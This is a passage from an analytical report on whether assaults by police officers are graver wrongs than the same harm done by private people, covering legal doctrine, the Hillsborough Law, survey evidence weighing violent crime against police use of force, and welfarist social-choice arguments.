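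Dicey criticized France for sending claims against officials to separate courts. Gardner thinks either separate or ordinary courts can satisfy the rule of law if they really hold officials to account. On this reading, Dicey's principle sets a minimum, to which Parliament or the courts can add liabilities that only officials face.

American qualified immunity can hold officials to a lower standard than private people. A police officer who breaks someone's arm can sometimes escape a lawsuit by showing that no earlier court had found very similar conduct unlawful, a defense that a private person doesn't have. In *Kisela v. Hughes* (2018), an officer in Tucson had shot a woman four times while she stood near her housemate holding a kitchen knife. The Supreme Court granted him immunity without deciding whether the shooting was lawful. The Court usually justifies the doctrine by arguing that fear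 of damages would distract officials and make them too timid.

Qualified immunity also produces an odd result in prisons. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that guards working for a private prison company could not claim it. A state prisoner whose arm is broken by a guard may therefore find it easier to win a section 1983 claim if the guard works for a company than if he works for the state, even if the guard's conduct is the same. The majority reasoned partly that competition between companies would keep private guards from becoming too timid, which does not imply that a public guard's violence is less serious.

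Criminal prosecutions face a similar obstacle. To convict the park ranger in the earlier example, prosecutors would have to prove that he acted wilfully, meaning here that he intended to deprive the hiker of a protected right or acted in reckless disregard of it. That is harder to prove than an intention to hit someone. The Supreme Court adopted this reading in *Screws v. United States* (1945), when it ordered a new trial for a Georgia sheriff who, with two other men, had beaten a handcuffed Black prisoner to death. The six extra levels matter only in cases that meet this test.

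The rules on police use of force also favour officers, though less than people sometimes suppose. Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), American courts have judged constitutional claims of excessive force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, with allowance for split-second decisions. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned an officer who stopped a driver over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the sill of the moving car and shot the driver. A lower court had considered only the moment when the officer was clinging to the car. The Supreme Court unanimously required judges to consider the earlier events as well.

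In England, anyone can use the criminal defence for honest but unreasonable mistakes, which protected the officers who shot de Menezes. The defence satisfies Dicey's principle, but it probably helps the police most, because they face confused and dangerous situations at work more often than other people do.

### Britain's new offences

In English law, only holders of public office can commit the crime of misconduct in public office. Judges developed the offence over centuries, and it covers officials who wilfully neglect their duty, or misbehave, so badly that they abuse the public's trust. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) report that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found the offence unclear and recommended replacing it with two new ones.

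The Bill, also known as the Hillsborough Law, would do this. It is named after the stadium in Sheffield where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. The police covered up their mistakes and blamed the crowd. The House of Commons approved the Bill unanimously on 14 July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). It is not yet law, and in early December 2026 it was still before the House of Lords. According to UK Parliament, the current text is the Lords version of 21 October. ExecProsec's petition to extend the Bill's rules on honesty to all legislators, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the date of the next vote.

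In the version of the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* that reached the Lords in July, the first replacement offence is using a public office to gain a benefit or cause someone a detriment when the holder knows, or ought to know, that this is seriously improper. The maximum sentence is 10 years. Jurors would have to consider factors including the harm done, any breach of trust towards vulnerable people and the potential damage to public confidence. So they could take into account the side effects that a welfarist emphasizes, but only as one factor among several.

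The second offence closely resembles Gardner's argument. It applies to people whose office gives them a duty to prevent death or serious injury. An office-holder commits it by breaching that duty and intentionally or recklessly causing such harm, or creating a significant risk of it, through conduct far below what anyone could reasonably expect. The Ministry of Justice has in mind police officers, firefighters and members of the armed forces, among others, but the offence would not cover a council librarian who punches a borrower. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

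Under the ordinary law in England, a person who recklessly inflicts a serious injury faces at most 5 years in prison. An officer who does the same could face 14 under the new offence, if his conduct meets its other conditions. But anyone who inflicts a serious injury intentionally can already receive a life sentence, whether or not he holds office, so the new offence doesn't raise the maximum for the worst assaults. Its largest effect is on recklessness, where one would expect a duty to protect to matter most, since a protector should be especially alert to the danger.

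The list of office-holders includes guards in privately run prisons, so people who work for private employers can commit these offences. An officer who quarrels over a parking space and never uses his position would not commit the first offence, and it is doubtful that he would commit the second. Reasonable excuse is a defence to both, and prosecutors must disprove it once the defendant has produced enough evidence to raise it. Prosecutions in England and Wales would also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. A victim could therefore bring a private prosecution for an ordinary assault without consent, but would need it for the special offence.

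Another part of the Bill makes it a crime for officials to mislead the public in a seriously improper way, with a maximum sentence of 2 years. The offence would cover some police chiefs who hide a beating, even if hiding it spared the neighbours a good deal of fear.

### Moral judgment, deterrence or unequal power?

The longer sentences for officers are not clear evidence that official violence is morally worse, or even that lawmakers think so. Someone who thought the two assaults equally wrong could also support them, to make up for officers' lower chance of conviction. Suppose a stranger who breaks an arm has a 40 per cent chance of conviction, and an officer has only a 20 per cent chance because his colleagues stay silent. At the bottom of the federal ranges, the expected sentence is 12 months for the stranger (40 per cent of 30) and 11.4 months for the officer (20 per cent of 57). Nearly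 doubling the officer's sentence therefore only restores the deterrent lost through the lower conviction rate. These percentages are made up, but Butler's figures on police shootings suggest that officers are seldom convicted.

Deterrence doesn't fully explain why the law punishes officials more severely. In explaining the extra ten years, Cahill described what Chauvin had done to Floyd and the trust he had abused. He did not present the added time as a way to offset a low chance of conviction. A legislator interested only in deterrence would also have little reason to limit the 14-year offence to people with a duty to protect, since a corrupt official without that duty may be just as hard to catch.

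Concern about unequal power fits *Bivens* well and *Bouyid* partly. It fits *Rookes* badly, because Lord Devlin considered private power and expressly refused to punish it. If legislators cared mainly about power, one would expect them to punish assaults by officers more harshly than assaults on officers. English law does the opposite for minor assaults. Common assault on an on-duty police officer carries up to 2 years in prison, compared with 6 months for the same assault on anyone else. Parliament has created no equivalent offence for an officer who commits common assault on a member of the public.

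The best legal support for a moral difference may come from rules that have nothing to do with the state. English sentencing guidance treats violence within a family or intimate relationship as more serious because it violates the trust and security that people should find there. Few judges would justify this only by the difficulty of convicting violent husbands. The American sentencing increase for abuse of trust and Cahill's first reason reflect the same idea, that betraying someone who was entitled to rely on you aggravates the injury. If that is the moral judgment behind the law, it supports Gardner's comparison between officers and parents more than the view that public office has a weight of its own.

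Even a consistent legal practice could be mistaken. Many American slave states punished an assault far more severely if the attacker was enslaved and the victim was white. Their legislators believed that status made the wrong more serious, but their agreement is no evidence that they were right. Philosophers who argue that officers should be liable to more punishment than other people therefore need a reason that doesn't depend on legislatures agreeing with them.

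## How many crimes would people accept to avoid one use of force by police?

A council deciding whether to pay for extra night patrols needs some figure for w, and neither philosophers nor judges have supplied one. Economists have tried asking the people who would live with the patrols. *The Value of Policing* (Holz, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how renters weigh violent crime against police use of force, and finds that they would accept about four more violent crimes to avoid one use of force. It also estimates how much of each an additional officer in Chicago prevents or causes.

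### Choosing a home

In August and September 2022, 1,035 American renters took an online survey in which they imagined having to move. Each respondent saw twelve different sets of five homes and chose a favourite from each set. The homes varied in monthly rent, floor area, school quality, and the yearly numbers of violent crimes and police uses of force per 10,000 residents.

A computer set these features at random, a method known as conjoint analysis, so crime and police use of force varied independently. In real cities, the two tend to be high in the same neighbourhoods, so it is hard to tell from rents which one people dislike more. To keep the task simple, Holz and colleagues varied only rent and one other feature within each set of five homes. They also screened out people who failed to choose a home that was both the cheapest and the safest on offer.

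The typical respondent would pay $9 more a month in rent for one fewer violent crime per 10,000 residents a year, and $35 more for one fewer use of force. The ratio of the unrounded amounts is 3.94, so this respondent would accept about four more violent crimes to avoid one use of force. To estimate the social cost of a violent crime, Holz and colleagues multiplied $9 by twelve months and by 4,348, the number of households that 10,000 people form in Chicago. The result is about $470,000, and the same method gives about $1.85 million for one use of force.

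Crime still mattered more to these renters overall, because it is much more common than police use of force. They would want about $900 off the monthly rent to move from a neighbourhood with fairly little violent crime to one with a lot, but only about $300 off to move from a neighbourhood with fairly little police use of force to one with a lot.

People may answer carelessly or try to look virtuous when their choices are imaginary and have no consequences. Holz and colleagues therefore ran a version with the housing office of a large North American university. Students looking for housing made similar choices and then received a list of ten recommended neighbourhoods based on their answers, so insincere answers would have led to bad recommendations. Their ratio was closer to six crimes per use of force than to the original four. Only 66 students took part, and the margin of error is wide,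 from about 3.5 to 16, but the result does not suggest that imaginary choices had inflated the original figure.

Black respondents would pay about twice as much as others to avoid a use of force. They would also pay more to avoid violent crime, so the ratio of the first amount to the second was only slightly higher for them, at 4.6 compared with 3.8. That difference could be due to chance.

### An extra officer in Chicago

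Police commanders send more officers out when they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of well-staffed and thinly staffed days could make it look as if officers cause crime. Chicago's duty roster makes it possible to avoid this problem.

Each officer there belongs to one of six groups for a year at a time. Each group works four days and then takes two off, so four groups are on duty every day. Because the groups differ in size, a district might have 164 officers scheduled on one day and 156 on another, for reasons unrelated to that day's crime. Holz and colleagues compared such days within the same district and month between 2010 and 2020, adjusting for holidays and the day of the week. As a check, they substituted crime figures from distant districts on the same dates, and the roster predicted those no better than chance.

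Adding ordinary patrol officers had no detectable effect on violent crime or on force, though their numbers varied too little for a precise estimate. The main results concern tactical officers, who proactively patrol high-crime places, often in unmarked cars, instead of answering emergency calls. One more tactical officer reduced violent crime in the district by 0.0072 incidents per shift and increased police use of force by 0.003. That is about one fewer violent crime every 140 shifts and one more use of force every 330.

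Both estimates are uncertain, especially the one for crime. The 95 per cent range is about zero to 0.014 for crime and about 0.001 to 0.005 for force.

### The weight at which the officer stops being worth the cost

Holz and colleagues report whether the officer is worth employing at their own ratio of 3.94 and at a ratio of 1, but not the ratio at which the answer changes. The calculation below is this report's own, based on their figures, and treats each use of force as equal to w violent crimes.

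1. A tactical officer works 187 shifts a year on average. That prevents 187 × 0.0072 = 1.346 violent crimes and adds 187 × 0.003 = 0.561 uses of force.
2. Employing the officer costs $152,100 a year. At $470,000 per violent crime, that is equivalent to 0.324 violent crimes.
3. After subtracting this cost, the officer's yearly benefit is 1.346 − 0.324 = 1.022 violent crimes.
4. The added force cancels this benefit when 0.561 × w = 1.022, so w = 1.82.

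The crimes prevented are worth about $633,000 a year. Set against this, the costs at three values of w are:

| Value of w | Cost of added force | Cost including employment | Net value of the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $264,000 | $416,000 | +$217,000 |
| 1.82 | $481,000 | $633,000 | 0 |
| 4 | $1,055,000 | $1,207,000 | −$574,000 |

If a use of force is no worse than a violent crime, the city gains from the officer. If it is four times as bad, as renters implied, the city loses more than half a million dollars a year. A councillor who can't put a number on w can still use this result if she is sure that one use of force is at least twice as bad as one violent crime, because the city loses at any weight of 2 or more.

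The figure of 1.82 is very uncertain. If the true effect on crime were one standard error smaller than the estimate (0.0037 instead of 0.0072), the break-even weight would be about 0.7, and if it were one standard error larger, about 3. Holz and colleagues therefore can't rule out that the officer breaks even at their own ratio. When they resampled the data, the officer prevented more than 3.94 violent crimes per use of force in about a fifth of the results.

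The break-even weight also depends on the price of a violent crime. Researchers who add up observed costs, such as lost property and awards to victims, get about $150,000, much less than surveys do. At that price, the officer's pay equals the cost of just over one violent crime a year, and the break-even weight falls to about 0.6. Hiring the officer would then be a net loss even if a use of force counted for somewhat less than a violent crime. People who agree about w may therefore still disagree about hiring officers because they put different values on preventing a violent crime.

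### What the renters were weighing

The survey asked about all police force, lawful or not, so the ratio of four is not an estimate of how much worse official violence is than private violence. It defined force as physical contact by an officer, directly or with equipment, to make someone comply. Pulling a man off the wife he is attacking and beating a handcuffed prisoner each count as one use of force.

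The break-even calculation also depends on how many of the uses of force are wrongful. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in five of the additional uses of force in Chicago was wrongful, and that the lawful ones counted for nothing. The officer would then add only about 0.11 wrongful uses of force a year, and w would have to exceed 9 before the city should do without her. Counting lawful force as nothing probably favours her too much, since it can injure people too.

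The harms also differ in severity. The violent crimes in the survey included murder, rape and kidnapping, while many uses of force involve only an officer twisting someone's arm. If respondents understood this, they were accepting four fairly serious harms to avoid one that is often slight, and the weight per injury would be higher than four. But they may have been picturing shootings they had seen on the news, in which case the weight would be lower.

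The ranges of numbers shown may also have influenced people's answers. Most respondents wanted a cheap home, and they saw rates of 75 to 250 violent crimes and 9 to 25 uses of force. Someone who noticed only whether a figure was high or low for its range would treat an increase of 16 uses of force like an increase of 175 crimes, which makes one use of force look about 11 times as bad as one crime. The actual ratio was well below that, so people must have paid some attention to the units. But this effect could still explain some of the gap between a ratio of one and a ratio of four.

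Perhaps the biggest problem is that choosing a home is a decision about one's own life. A young man who expects the police to stop him more often than robbers do has good reason to pay more to avoid police force, even if he thinks a mugger and a violent officer do equally serious wrongs. In a follow-up survey of 256 people, 54 per cent said they preferred less police force because they or someone they knew might become an unfair victim, or because of harm to the wider community. Holz and colleagues take this as evidence that people dislike force for its own sake and not just as a sign of a bad neighbourhood. That seems right, but people can fear becoming victims of police force without thinking it a more serious wrong than the same harm by a private person.

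In the same follow-up, 37 per cent of respondents said they had used police force to guess at other features of the neighbourhood, and about half of these gave no other reason for caring about it. Excluding everyone who had guessed in this way lowered the ratio to 3.3. When Holz and colleagues gave some people a separate score for the area's quality of life, the ratio in that group was 4.7. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, so four crimes per use of force is a reasonable summary of how much renters want to avoid police force, whatever their reasons.

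Holz and colleagues also defend the ratio with other evidence, including Ang's finding that police killings affect students more than other homicides do. They note that Chicago paid an average of about $557,000 per police lawsuit in 2024, excluding wrongful convictions, while the median award for an ordinary assault between private people is about $55,000. This comparison is weak because a few huge payments can raise an average without affecting a median, and a city can afford to pay much more than most people who get into fights. For gunshot wounds that need medical treatment, the median award against private people is about $441,000, not far below the Chicago average.

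### Experiments on betrayal

Asking people to judge a wrong, instead of asking them to choose where to live, avoids some of these problems. *Betrayal aversion: When agents of protection become agents of harm* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2003) reports five studies. In some of them, people read about crimes and decided how severely to punish the offender. They chose harsher punishments and reported stronger negative feelings when the offender had a duty to protect against that harm, or had promised to, than when someone without such a duty committed the same crime.

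This is close to a direct test of Gardner's argument, and the judgments favor it. Like his argument, they give no special support to the idea that public office matters.

The same research measured people's aversion to airbags that can cause harm. In one choice, the first car's airbag left drivers with a 2 per cent chance of dying in a serious crash. The second car's airbag reduced this to 1 per cent but added a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first car, almost doubling their risk of death. When the additional 0.01 per cent risk was unrelated to the airbag, most people chose the safer car.

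Later experiments have mostly studied betrayal in games with money. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who can share the profit or keep it. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) compared this game with a gamble that had the same odds and payoffs but was decided by chance. In six countries, including Brazil and Oman, people were generally less willing to take the risk when another person decided the outcome.

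This is only indirect support for the 2003 findings, because being let down by a business partner is very different from being hit by a protector. Something other than betrayal, such as a general dislike of losses, might also explain the result. A later experiment, *What you don't know won't hurt you*, was an attempt to isolate betrayal by keeping the chance of it the same and varying whether investors could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. People invested about a third less when they could find out.

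That result makes it harder to use betrayal aversion as evidence of a graver wrong. The partner's betrayal is equally wrong whether or not the investor learns of it, so people were partly trying to avoid the experience of knowing, which a welfarist already counts as a harm.

### When people rate the same blow by an officer and a civilian

A study at Indiana University found that people judged acts such as a punch, if anything, less harshly when a police officer did them than when a civilian did. This suggests that people don't simply think everything is worse when an officer does it. In *Moral Evaluations of Police and Civilian Use of Force*, Celestin (2019) showed 667 people short descriptions of an encounter during the investigation of a reported crime. Each description gave one action by the officer and one by the civilian, ranging from a wave to a gunshot to the head. Participants rated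 how acceptable the second action was, how much punishment it deserved, and whether it was insufficient, appropriate or excessive.

Participants tended to find it somewhat excessive when an officer responded to physical force with the same act, such as a punch for a punch. They found it even more excessive when a civilian responded to an officer this way.

This doesn't refute the view that official violence is worse. The officer in the descriptions had come to investigate a crime, and participants were told that other things might have happened before the blow, so they could easily assume he had a good reason for it. Celestin suspects that people assume from the start that the police are allowed to use force and that civilians are not allowed to use it against them. That assumption doesn't apply to an officer who loses his temper and breaks an innocent passer-by's arm, and nobody in this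 study judged a case like that.

Celestin also combined the ratings into a scale of moral severity for each role, on which a punch in the face scores about 4.0 for an officer and 4.3 for a civilian. The analysis fixed a wave at 1 and a shot to the head at 6 on both scales, so they can't show whether a punch or a shot is worse when an officer does it than when a civilian does. Dividing one punch score by the other therefore wouldn't give a value for w.

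They are more useful for comparing different acts by an officer. Tasing someone and headbutting him scored almost the same for physical force, but participants thought the headbutt was morally worse. They also judged handcuffing someone to be morally less bad than calling him a thug. In a follow-up, 399 students rated how likely it was that a person performing each act was a police officer. The less an act seemed like something the police do, the worse people had judged it relative to its physical force.

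This pattern has two plausible explanations. People may be sensibly guessing at the officer's purpose, since an officer who uses a taser is probably trying to control someone, whereas one who headbutts a man has probably lost his temper. Or people may have become used to tasers and handcuffs, and assume that whatever the police commonly do is acceptable. Celestin favours something like the second explanation and cites other research in which people judged common behaviour more leniently. If that is right, familiarity could make people underestimate how wrong some routine police violence is.

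### A moral difference or a bias?

People feel something similar about airbags, so the feeling that a protector's violence is worse could be a bias. But a feeling can be mistaken in one case and right in another, and people's anger at printers doesn't show that they are wrong to be angry at someone who cheats them. The 2003 studies of crimes are better evidence than the airbag studies because the offenders had real duties and people were judging what the offenders deserved. Even so, harsher punishment could partly reflect the victim's additional distress or the need to deter people in positions of trust.

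The reaction might also have spread because it is useful. Aimone and Houser (2011) found in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* that groups with betrayal-averse members had more reciprocity and more profitable exchanges than groups without them. A town whose residents react strongly to violent officers may similarly end up with better officers. This is a reason to keep the reaction, but it makes the reaction weaker evidence that an officer's assault is a graver wrong, since people would benefit from having it even if the assault were no worse.

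Disagreement between people adds to the doubt. In Celestin's study, participants who trusted the police less wanted more punishment for officers and less for civilians for the same acts. Some participants may have disagreed only about the facts, because they made different guesses about what happened before the blow. But if their feelings about the police directly affected their moral judgment, at least one group was wrong.

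The judgments about criminal betrayal give some support to the view that harm by a protector is a worse wrong, because they fit what most people already think about parents and guardians. A person might reasonably take them as a reason to set w above 1, but they give no reason to set it at 4 instead of 1.2. Whether Chicago should hire the tactical officer depends on which of those values is used.

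## Can a sum of welfare register who did the harm?

A council that sets w above 1 because the officer's wrong is graver cannot include that extra weight in its calculations if it judges policies by adding up how well off people end up.

Suppose a stranger breaks a passer-by's arm in outcome S, and a police officer breaks it in outcome O. Neither attacker enjoys the attack or suffers for it, and nobody learns who did it. In both outcomes, the passer-by has a welfare of 36, and the officer and the stranger have 64 each.

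Utilitarians compare outcomes by the sum W = u1 + u2 + ... + un, where u1 is the first person's welfare and n is the number of people. Here W is 36 + 64 + 64 = 164 in both outcomes. If each person's welfare is the same in S as in O, the two sums must be equal, however many people there are.

A formula that uses only welfare levels can't register who did the harm, however it combines them. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and could do this by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. Egalitarians dislike gaps in welfare, and could subtract half the difference between the best-off and the worst-off person. The last formula in the table does take account of who did the harm, because it subtracts 5 units for each assault by an official.

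| Formula | S (stranger) | O (officer) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 164 | 164 |
| Prioritarian sum of square roots | 22 | 22 |
| Egalitarian: sum minus half the gap | 150 | 150 |
| Sum minus 5 per official assault | 164 | 159 |

The last formula is still a sum, but it isn't welfarist, because the 5 units it subtracts are not a loss to anybody, unlike the fear that an officer's assault can cause. The obstacle to taking account of who did the harm is therefore welfarism rather than addition.

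The economist Ng (1990) proposes using welfarism only for the moral assessment of consequences, which is compatible with the view that the officer committed the graver wrong. But councils mostly compare policies by their consequences, so the proposal would not give them a reason to set w above 1.

### Could the officer's victim be worse off after all?

A welfarist might deny that the passer-by's welfare is the same in both outcomes. The passer-by would probably rather be hurt by a stranger than by an officer, just as the renters in the American survey wanted to avoid police force. If her life goes better when she gets what she wants, even when she doesn't know she has got it, then O is worse for her.

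Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, say that welfarism is attractive only if welfare includes everything that makes a life good for the person living it, such as liberty, autonomy and good relationships as well as pleasure. A welfarist could add "not being attacked by one's protectors" to the list.

Neither move is very satisfying. If the victim never learns of it, an attack by a protector seems to belong on the list only because it is a worse wrong. The welfarist would then be relying on the judgment that welfare was supposed to explain.

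Counting preferences has a different drawback, because some people's preferences are vicious. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find the presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the passer-by's wish not to be hurt by an officer counts, so does the majority's wish for officers to drive the minority out. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang would exclude malicious preferences from the total. That seems right, but it requires looking at why people want things as well as how well off they are, which already goes beyond welfarism.

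### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that three assumptions lead to a sum of utilities:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, so we can represent them by expected utility.
2. Society's preferences, or those of an observer judging on its behalf, obey the same axioms.
3. Whenever every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

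It follows that society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights may differ from person to person unless we also assume impartiality. Unequal weights still wouldn't reflect who did the harm, because doubling the weight on the passer-by's utility doubles the importance of her broken arm no matter who broke it.

Only the third assumption, Pareto indifference, excludes information about the wrongdoer. An observer who uses the last formula in the table can satisfy the other two by choosing the gamble with the highest expected score. But she violates Pareto indifference, because she prefers S to O when the passer-by, the officer and the stranger are all indifferent. She can reject this assumption and still accept that Harsanyi's proof is valid.

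Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference with Goodin's principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. They argue that without this principle, we might recommend changes that benefit nobody and may even hurt everybody.

This is an awkward challenge for anyone who gives official violence intrinsic weight. By stipulation, S is better for nobody, so they have to say that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. That isn't absurd, since many people would think it better if a forgotten composer got the credit for her symphony, rather than the plagiarist who stole it, even after both had died.

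She might also point out that two real policies almost never leave each person exactly as well off under one as under the other. Without such ties, Pareto indifference rules nothing out, and a council could satisfy it while ranking its options entirely by who committed the violence. Blackorby and colleagues rule this out by adding two requirements. The council's method must cover every conceivable case, and its ranking of two options must depend only on facts about those two.

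Suppose the council rejects night patrols only because an officer would cause one of the injuries. A second patrol scheme would leave everyone exactly as well off, but a stranger would cause that injury. Pareto indifference requires the council to rank the two schemes equally, so it must reject the second as well. Its ranking of any two options can't depend on a third, so it must reject the second scheme even if nobody proposed the first. The officer's role therefore made no difference to the decision.

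### A tiny benefit to everyone

One can plausibly reject Pareto indifference, but it is harder to reject the weak Pareto principle, that one outcome is better than another if everyone is better off in it. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that, given one further assumption, anyone who counts something besides welfare must sometimes reject this principle too.

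The proof is short, and the two broken arms can illustrate it:

1. In a city of 100 people, S and O leave everyone equally well off, and total welfare is 6,000 in each. An evaluator subtracts 5 units for an official assault, so S scores 6,000 and O scores 5,995.
2. Now change O slightly by giving everybody, including the passer-by, a little more of something they all like. A better breakfast worth 0.01 units each will do. This new outcome, O+, scores 5,996.
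3. The evaluator still ranks S above O+, although all 100 people are better off in O+.

The further assumption is continuity, which means that a small enough increase in some good changes the evaluator's score only slightly. Given continuity, the size of the extra weight doesn't matter, because even if w were 1.001, some benefit would be too small to close the gap between O and S. Kaplow and Shavell find this troubling because the people who lose out on breakfast include the victim for whose sake we presumably gave official violence extra weight.

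The conflict is smaller than it sounds. With an extra weight of 5 units, the evaluator will never give up more than 5 units of total welfare, or 0.05 units per person in the city, to have the stranger commit the assault instead of the officer. Anyone who thinks official violence is bad in itself presumably expects to give up some welfare to avoid it, and Kaplow and Shavell have shown that the loss might fall on everyone. Lexical priority is much harder to defend against this objection, because a person who gives it to avoiding official violence will prefer S even if everyone would be 50 units better off in O.

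Howard Chang objects to Kaplow and Shavell's assumption of continuity because it would also rule out leximin, a purely welfarist rule. Leximin ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, then, in a tie, by the position of the second worst-off, and so on. If the worst-off person is equally well off in two outcomes, even a tiny gain for that person in one of them outweighs any advantage for everyone else in the other. If the assumption excludes even some welfarist rules, it needs more defence than Kaplow and Shavell gave it.

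Without continuity, an evaluator can give extra weight to official violence and still satisfy the weak Pareto principle. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), Chang mentions using fairness only as a tie-breaker. The evaluator would compare total welfare first and consider who did the harm only when the totals are equal. S would then rank above O, and O+ would rank above S, as the Pareto principle requires. But a tie-breaker would almost never affect a real decision. If patrols prevent three assaults by strangers and cause one by an officer, total welfare is higher with them, so the council would choose them without considering who committed the assaults.

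Chang's main proposal is more useful. It treats fairness as a right that people can waive. If everyone would be better off with some other outcome than with the fair one, they would all agree to waive the right. Otherwise, fairness still counts. It still counts in the case of the patrols, because they leave the person whose arm the officer breaks worse off. The Pareto principle doesn't apply to a choice that is good for some people and bad for others, so a council that accepts the principle can still give that person's injury extra weight.

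Chang's method can rank two options differently depending on whether a third is available. Blackorby and colleagues do not allow this, and Kaplow and Shavell call it absurd. Chang replies that whether someone waives a right often depends on what will happen otherwise. That is true of people who are bargaining, but the passer-by in the alley has no chance to bargain.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) raised a separate objection in a comment on the theorem. They accepted that the result holds for a single society with fixed utility functions. But social choice theorists usually define welfarism more strongly, as requiring the same ranking of welfare levels in every possible society. Suppose one city gives extra weight to its worst-off residents because of its history, and another city does not. Each ranks its options purely by welfare, but something other than welfare explains why their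 rankings differ. Kaplow and Shavell would need more assumptions to rule this out.

Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that the point was correct but irrelevant. They were criticizing principles like "the punishment must fit the crime", which distinguish between outcomes within one society even when everyone's welfare is the same. They seem to be right about official violence. S and O are outcomes in the same city, and a city that ranks its own options purely by welfare must treat them as equal, whatever other cities do. Chang's waivable rights are more useful to someone who wants w above 1.

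### Sen's case against welfarism

Amartya Sen concludes from a conflict of this kind that we should give up the Pareto principle. The example below follows Blackorby and colleagues' presentation. In x, person 1 is poor and hungry, and person 2 is rich. In y, person 1 has received some of person 2's food. In z, person 1 has received no food but is a sadist, and the government lets him torture person 2.

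| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Total welfare rises from 140 in x to 150 in y, and the worse-off person gains, so most welfarists will approve of sharing the food. But the numbers for z are the same as for y, so those welfarists must approve of the torture as well. Sen thinks this shows that we need to know where people's welfare comes from.

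Blackorby and colleagues answer that our horror at torture comes from knowing how terribly its victims suffer, often for years. To accept the example, we must believe that being tortured is no worse than losing some food, and that torturing someone can make up for going hungry. A real government would also have to pass a general law rather than one for a single named sadist, and such a law would do enormous damage. They add that if the numbers in z were 71 and 81, anyone who still preferred y would be choosing the outcome that is worse for both people.

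Their first point is a good reason to distrust our reaction to the example. It is less convincing as a defence of welfarism, because a person can accept the stipulated numbers, notice how strange they are and still think that a sadist's pleasure shouldn't count in favour of torture.

In *Equality of What?*, Sen points out that a person rejects welfarism if they count pleasure in other people's deprivation for even slightly less than an equally intense pleasure in food. They don't have to think the pleasure is wrong or disregard it altogether. Sen calls welfarism "an extremist position" because it leaves out all information except welfare.

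Sen's argument shows that welfarism leaves something out, but not that the assailant's job is part of what is missing. Nobody enjoyed anything in S or O, so an evaluator who disregarded all sadistic pleasure would still rank them equally. The argument makes it possible to give official violence extra weight, but the reason for doing so must come from somewhere else, such as the officer's duty to protect the passer-by.

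### Looking only at the recipients

Thomas Pogge's objection applies more widely than Sen's, because it covers some theories that don't use welfare. In *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice* (2004), he calls a theory "purely recipient-oriented" if it judges options only by how they affect the people on the receiving end. Utilitarianism fits this description, and so does John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary representatives choose principles for a society without knowing who in it they represent. Rawls measures how people are doing by their liberties, opportunities and income, not by their welfare, but his representatives still care only about what their clients end up with.

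Pogge thinks the mistake is clearest in criminal justice. Rawls was willing to accept some strict-liability laws, under which a court can convict people who were not at fault, if the danger to everyone's liberty would otherwise be greater. Pogge argues that the same reasoning could justify looser limits on how the police pursue and question suspects, lower standards of evidence and draconian punishments for offences like drunk driving.

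In *Three Problems with Contractarian-Consequentialist Ways of Assessing Social Institutions*, Pogge (1995) imagines combining such reforms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country lowers the standard of evidence in murder trials and executes more of the people it convicts. It then kills 50 more innocent people a year, but deterrence prevents 200 murders. Every citizen's risk of an undeserved violent death goes down. A person who knew nothing about her place in this society, and cared only about her own chances, would vote for the reform.

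By the lowest estimate Pogge cites, drunk driving was causing 10,000 deaths a year on American roads, which gave a resident about a 1 in 400 chance of dying that way over seventy years. If executing some drunk drivers would prevent many more deaths than it caused, a purely recipient-oriented theory would seem to recommend it. Pogge accepts some trade between punishment and safety, since he thinks grave and repeated drunk driving should bring significantly harsher punishment than it did. But he objects to making that trade as if an execution and a road death were the same kind of loss.

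Pogge's explanation is that we look at these harms from two positions. As possible victims, we may not care whether an official or a criminal hurts us. As citizens who impose a legal system on other people, we give more weight to harms that officials inflict in our name than to harms that the system fails to prevent. He thinks a theory of justice has to balance the two positions. That implies a multiplier w above 1, but no lexical priority for harms by officials. The imaginary reform of murder trials would pass only if w were below 4.

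Steinhoff's doubts about acting in the citizens' name apply here too. Pogge's argument is also limited in scope, because it contrasts harms that social rules mandate or authorize with harms that they merely fail to prevent. A wrongful execution is clearly of the first kind. But the rules forbid an officer to break a passer-by's arm in a fit of temper, so his assault looks more like the stranger's, which they failed to prevent. Pogge's argument therefore better supports giving extra weight to unjust laws, unjust convictions and beatings that superiors approve than to the assault in the original pair.

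### Letting rules do the work

In reply, utilitarians can agree that we should treat official violence as special, and explain why in terms of welfare.

R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles that we can teach to children and remember under stress. At the critical level, with plenty of time and full information, we work out which principles would do the most good if people accepted them. A utilitarian who thinks well at the critical level won't tell people to calculate the effects of everything they do, because people would calculate badly and usually in their own favour.

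Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), defends utilitarianism mainly as a guide for governments. Officials know roughly how a policy will affect most people but little about any one person, and they have to act in public, through general rules. So a utilitarian government chooses between rules that everybody knows about and can't secretly make an exception whenever one would be useful.

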